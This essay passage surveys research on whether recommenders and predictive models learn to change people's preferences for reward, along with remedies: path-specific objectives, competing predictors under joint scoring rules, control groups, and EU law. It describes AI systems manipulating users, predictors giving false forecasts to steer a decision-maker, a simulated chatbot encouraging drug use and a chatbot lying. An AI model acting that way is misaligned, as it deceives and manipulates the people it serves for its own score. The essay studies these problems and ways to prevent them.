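X's algorithm changed some people's opinions, but the experiment provides no evidence that it had learned to. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. They came more often from political activists and less than half as often from news organisations. Such a feed could come from a myopic system that promoted whatever was likely to get an immediate reaction, or from a deliberate choice by the company. People also used X more after switching to the algorithmic feed, but a more entertaining feed would explain that even if nobody's opinions had changed.

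The bedtime experiment comes closer, because the recommender apparently used people's reactions to keep them watching. But a company employee, not the recommender, decided to boost the clips. Better predictions of what people would watch next can explain the later recommendations.

Researchers could detect a strategy in a log of recommendations if the log included the system's estimates of immediate and later reward. They would look for the pattern seen in the simulation, where the recommender repeatedly shows certain users items they are unlikely to click on and recovers the loss later. Even then, the recommender might be testing what those users like, so researchers would need to show that the later gain came from a change in the users and not from better information about them.

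An experiment could test whether a recommender learns to change its users because the changes raise its reward. Suppose a company trains two copies of a recommender on live users with the same reward, which counts engagement over a single day. One copy keeps the same group of people for several months, while the other gets a new random group every day. Only the first copy can earn more reward from changes it made to its users in earlier weeks. The company then freezes both copies and gives each a new group of users for a few months. At the end, it shows everyone the same feed. If the first copy's new users have changed more, and in ways that make them engage more with that feed, the first copy probably learned to change users because doing so raised its reward during training.

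The first copy would also predict its training users' preferences better, which might make it a better recommender in general, so the company would have to check that both copies were equally good at predicting what people neither had been trained on like. If the effect were as small as most of those on opinions, the experiment would need far more people than academic researchers can recruit. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants even for a 23-minute session.

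## Measures for deploying such systems safely

A developer can stop rewarding a system for changing people without first proving that it has learned to change them. Path-specific objectives are meant to remove this reward from systems that choose actions, such as recommenders, and joint scoring rules are meant to remove it from systems that advise someone else. Either kind of system can still influence people by accident, so companies also need to measure whether their users are changing.

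### Giving no credit for changed preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want for it and a system could do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political views are an example. Designers who can't say which views a person ought to hold can still make sure a system has no incentive to change them.

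Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it, while a path-specific objective credits only the reward that the action produces through permitted causal paths. A recommender trained with such an objective scores each future click as though its recommendations had not affected the person's preferences.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strong-left reader clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Suppose that seeing one right-wing article doubles this reader's chance of clicking on the next left-wing article to 80 per cent. This figure is invented and much larger than anything in the field experiments. Suppose also that the recommender shows two articles, and the second is always left-wing.

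| First article | Chance of a click on it | Actual chance of a click on the second | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right-wing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The ordinary score is higher when the system starts with the right-wing article. The path-specific score is calculated using the reader's original 40 per cent for the second article, so starting with the right-wing article no longer gives a higher score.

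Suppose instead that right-wing articles have no effect, but seeing a left-wing article raises the chance of a click on the next one from 40 to 60 per cent. The path-specific score for two left-wing articles is still 0.80, because it excludes the increase, and this is still the highest available. The recommender therefore shows both articles, and the reader becomes keener on left-wing content even though the recommender no longer has an incentive to change the reader.

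Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state "stable" if side effects like this are unlikely to do harm, and their method is safe only when the state is stable. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They add that stability would fail if the content that interests someone most would also radicalise them.

A penalty on preference shifts would discourage the recommender from showing the second left-wing article. A path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises the shift, so the system can still respond when people change for their own reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. A robot with an ordinary reward pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the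 long way round and earns 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path.

A recommender could start each decision from the person's current preferences. This would answer Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that a fixed model of the user goes out of date. But any change the recommender causes by accident would become part of the next starting point, so small changes could add up.

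Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training repeatedly copies the most successful recommenders. They changed only the score used for this selection, and tried three versions. The first was calculated from users' initial preferences, the second from the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and the third from the assumption that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

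All three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences with almost no loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping had slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. Since the recommenders were about equally accurate with and without the new scores, some of the original drift probably came from the incentive, not just from better predictions. But much of the drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulation guarantees that users change.

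The method is harder to use on real people. Designers have to decide which parts of a person's life are delicate and find a way to observe them. They also need to know how the person would have responded if they had developed different preferences. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot establish this without further assumptions, so a platform would have to rely on a simulation of its users, and any errors in the simulation would carry over to the system.

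### Predictors that compete with each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers predictors that advise a decision-maker. For example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. The most accurate forecast for these patients is 70 per cent. With that forecast, the unit withholds the extra care, 90 per cent of them die, and the forecast is wrong by 20 points. Any higher forecast would trigger the extra care, which would lower the death rate to 20 per cent and make the forecast wrong by more than 50 points.

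The unit could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each course of action. An accurate predictor would give a risk of 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The unit would then provide the care, and the predictor's expected squared error would be 0.16. If the predictor falsely gave 95 per cent with care, the unit would withhold it, and the expected squared error would be 0.09, because a 90 per cent risk is easier to predict than a 20 per cent risk. Nobody would discover that the forecast was false, because the unit would never provide the extra care.

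A 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm shows that this problem is general. If a single predictor advises someone who always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that they take the best one. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. In one version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Here is how that works when two predictors, A and B, both correctly say 90 per cent without extra care:

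| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | What the unit does | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Gives the care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Gives the care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | Withholds the care | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Neither predictor gains by steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome, because that reduces both predictors' errors equally and the scores depend only on the difference between them. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this kind can give the guarantee. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary training to produce honest advice of this kind.

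Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks, eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the action that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson designed the training calculation to reward steering by including each forecast's effect on that choice. Under the ordinary objective, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, while its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

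In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could no longer affect the choice. The results come from a toy environment, and Hudson calls for tests with real data.

The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In practice they may know different things, or share a mistake that competition won't expose. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In an example from the paper, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so the forecasts can still influence which dish the diner orders. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search even a very long list with few comparisons. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can still be somewhat wrong, unless the decision-maker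 sometimes chooses at random.

Better scoring can't remove a recommender platform's own incentive to change its viewers. Suppose competing predictors honestly report that a certain series of videos will make someone click far more next month. A platform that wants clicks will then show the series, even though the predictors have no incentive to change the viewer. Their reports also give the platform better information about how to do it.

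### Finding out whether people have changed

To measure accidental influence, a company needs a comparison group that its system has influenced less or not at all. It could give a small random group a feed that does not use their personal history, and keep them on it for months. Some of them should be new users, because the X experiment suggests that people keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to. If the group made up 1 per cent of users and used the service 35 per cent less, as people with random feeds did on the Indian app, total use would fall by about 0.35 per cent. The comparison would show how much personalisation changes people, but not how they would develop without any influence, since no feed is neutral.

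When people rate or label items, the company can stop them from copying the system's prediction by asking for their answer first. But Glickman and Sharot found that even these first answers can drift towards a system's bias over time, so it is safer to score the system against answers from people who never see its output.

A company can also test whether a gain in accuracy comes from a better model or from changed people. Suppose it introduces a new recommender but keeps a random group of users on the old one. Six months later it shows both groups the same random selection of items and tests both click predictors on both groups. The errors might look like this:

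| Click predictor | Error on people who had the old recommender | Error on people who had the new recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| New | 0.19 | 0.16 |

If the company tested each predictor only on that predictor's own users, it would see the error fall from 0.20 to 0.16 and might credit the new model with all the improvement. The first column shows that the new model reduces the error by only 0.01 on the same people. The other 0.03 comes from differences that developed between the groups during the six months.

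For a fair comparison, the engineers would have to train both predictors on people outside the two groups, since a model trained on months of someone's data will predict that person better. They would also need to compare click rates, because people who click on almost nothing are easy to predict too.

### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When patients can't make their own decisions, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Relatives are often wrong, and most patients have left no written instructions (an advance directive). Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a statistical model that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a language model trained further on material from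 the individual patient, such as emails and medical records.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler prototype, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were correct in up to 70.6 per cent of cases and did better than the participants' partners.

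In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that such a model could become more accurate by changing what patients want. He argues that training rewards accuracy however a model achieves it, and that telling people what they prefer can make them prefer it. He imagines a patient who wants surgery although the model predicted a preference for radiation. The doctor offers to show the patient gruesome pictures of surgical accidents, because the patient's choice is lowering the model's accuracy score.

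Sharadin thinks we should not accept a model influencing patients to make its predictions more accurate, just as we would not accept this from a doctor. The objection does not apply to influence that is only a side effect of a prediction. A hospital can remove a doctor's incentive to influence patients in this way, but Sharadin says researchers have no way to prove that a model lacks it. Sharadin argues that researchers owe patients that assurance before any research involving patients begins, and that ethics boards should block such research until researchers can give it. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin extends the objection to personalised models and suggests making advance directives a condition of publicly subsidised non-emergency care.

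But an unconscious patient can't read a prediction, so the model would have to influence someone else, or influence patients before they lose capacity. The Swiss prototype learned from existing survey answers, which its predictions could not have changed. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a model scored only on such answers has no incentive to change anyone's preferences. Researchers could therefore provide much of the assurance Sharadin wants by training and selecting models, including every updated version, only on answers from people who have never seen the predictions.

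Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, welcome a suggestion that a model that predicts patients' preferences could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to approve or edit. People who labelled text with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen accepted most of them, and people might do the same with a draft directive. If developers counted each approved draft as a correct prediction, a more persuasive model would score better. Asking people to answer the most important questions before they see the draft would reduce this risk.

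Relatives could be influenced too. Suppose they would have disagreed with the model in 40 per cent of cases, but seeing its prediction changes their minds in half of those. Agreement between the model and the final decision then rises from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the patients' wishes have not changed and the model is no better at predicting them. Hospital records would not reveal the mistakes, because a patient who dies after doctors withhold treatment can't say that the prediction was wrong.

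Earp and colleagues reply to Sharadin's separate worry that small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, but not to the argument about shaping preferences. Parts of their plan are still relevant to that argument. They would test the model by asking healthy people about hypothetical situations and comparing their answers with the predictions. Where possible, they would also study people close to losing capacity. Doctors and relatives would remain responsible for decisions, and the model would use each type of data only with consent. They mainly argue that the model has to be better than the present arrangements, not perfect, and that only building and testing one can show whether it is.

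A test in which people answer first could provide both the evidence that supporters want and much of the assurance that Sharadin demands, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But the test wouldn't show how relatives react to a prediction at the bedside. That would need a separate study, and Sharadin's case for caution is stronger on that question.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, suggests replacing the prediction with a search of the patient's messages and records. Software would show relevant statements word for word, with their date and context, as evidence for or against a treatment. If the patient never said anything relevant, a personalised model's prediction would only be a guess based on other people's data. The search removes any reward for making a prediction come true, but the software still selects which statements relatives see, which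 could sway them.

### What EU law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of substantially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

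Of the cases described so far, the simulated chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs comes closest to what the Act bans. If a company released such a chatbot in the EU, a regulator could point to likely serious harm. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended that harm. The Act's wording is less clear on whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if training produced it and nobody chose it. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might not cover this case, because its list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility.

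The ban covers severe manipulation but not most gradual or accidental influence. It would probably not cover a film site whose predicted ratings pull viewers' ratings towards them, or a chatbot that lies about a hotel booking, since the harm from such a lie is usually too small. A recommender that slowly polarised its readers would be a difficult case, because it shows people real articles that they can see and judge, and a regulator would have to connect many small influences to a particular decision and a significant harm. A patient preference predictor would not violate the ban just by being wrong or by influencing a family.

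Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies whether or not manipulation has been proved. It requires online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which TikTok, YouTube and X all exceed. The first designated platforms have had to comply since August 2023.

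Choosing this option stops the platform from tailoring that feed to a profile of the user. But the platform only has to offer the option, which does not protect people who never choose it. A feed without profiling can still promote whatever is most popular overall, including inflammatory posts. The experiment on X also suggests that the option may not undo changes that have already happened.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer a recommendation option that is not based on profiling. It does not cover smaller platforms, a newspaper that recommends its own articles, or a hospital's prediction model. It also would not stop a company from training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, because it concerns how platforms select and rank content. People who choose the option may differ from those who don't, so they are not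 the comparison group that researchers need.

Other parts of the Digital Services Act could help fill that gap. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, including the effects of their recommenders on public debate and mental well-being. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study such risks. Neither requires a platform to keep a randomly chosen group of users without personalisation or to test its old and new models on the same people. Researchers may have no suitable data to request unless the platform has already run such experiments.
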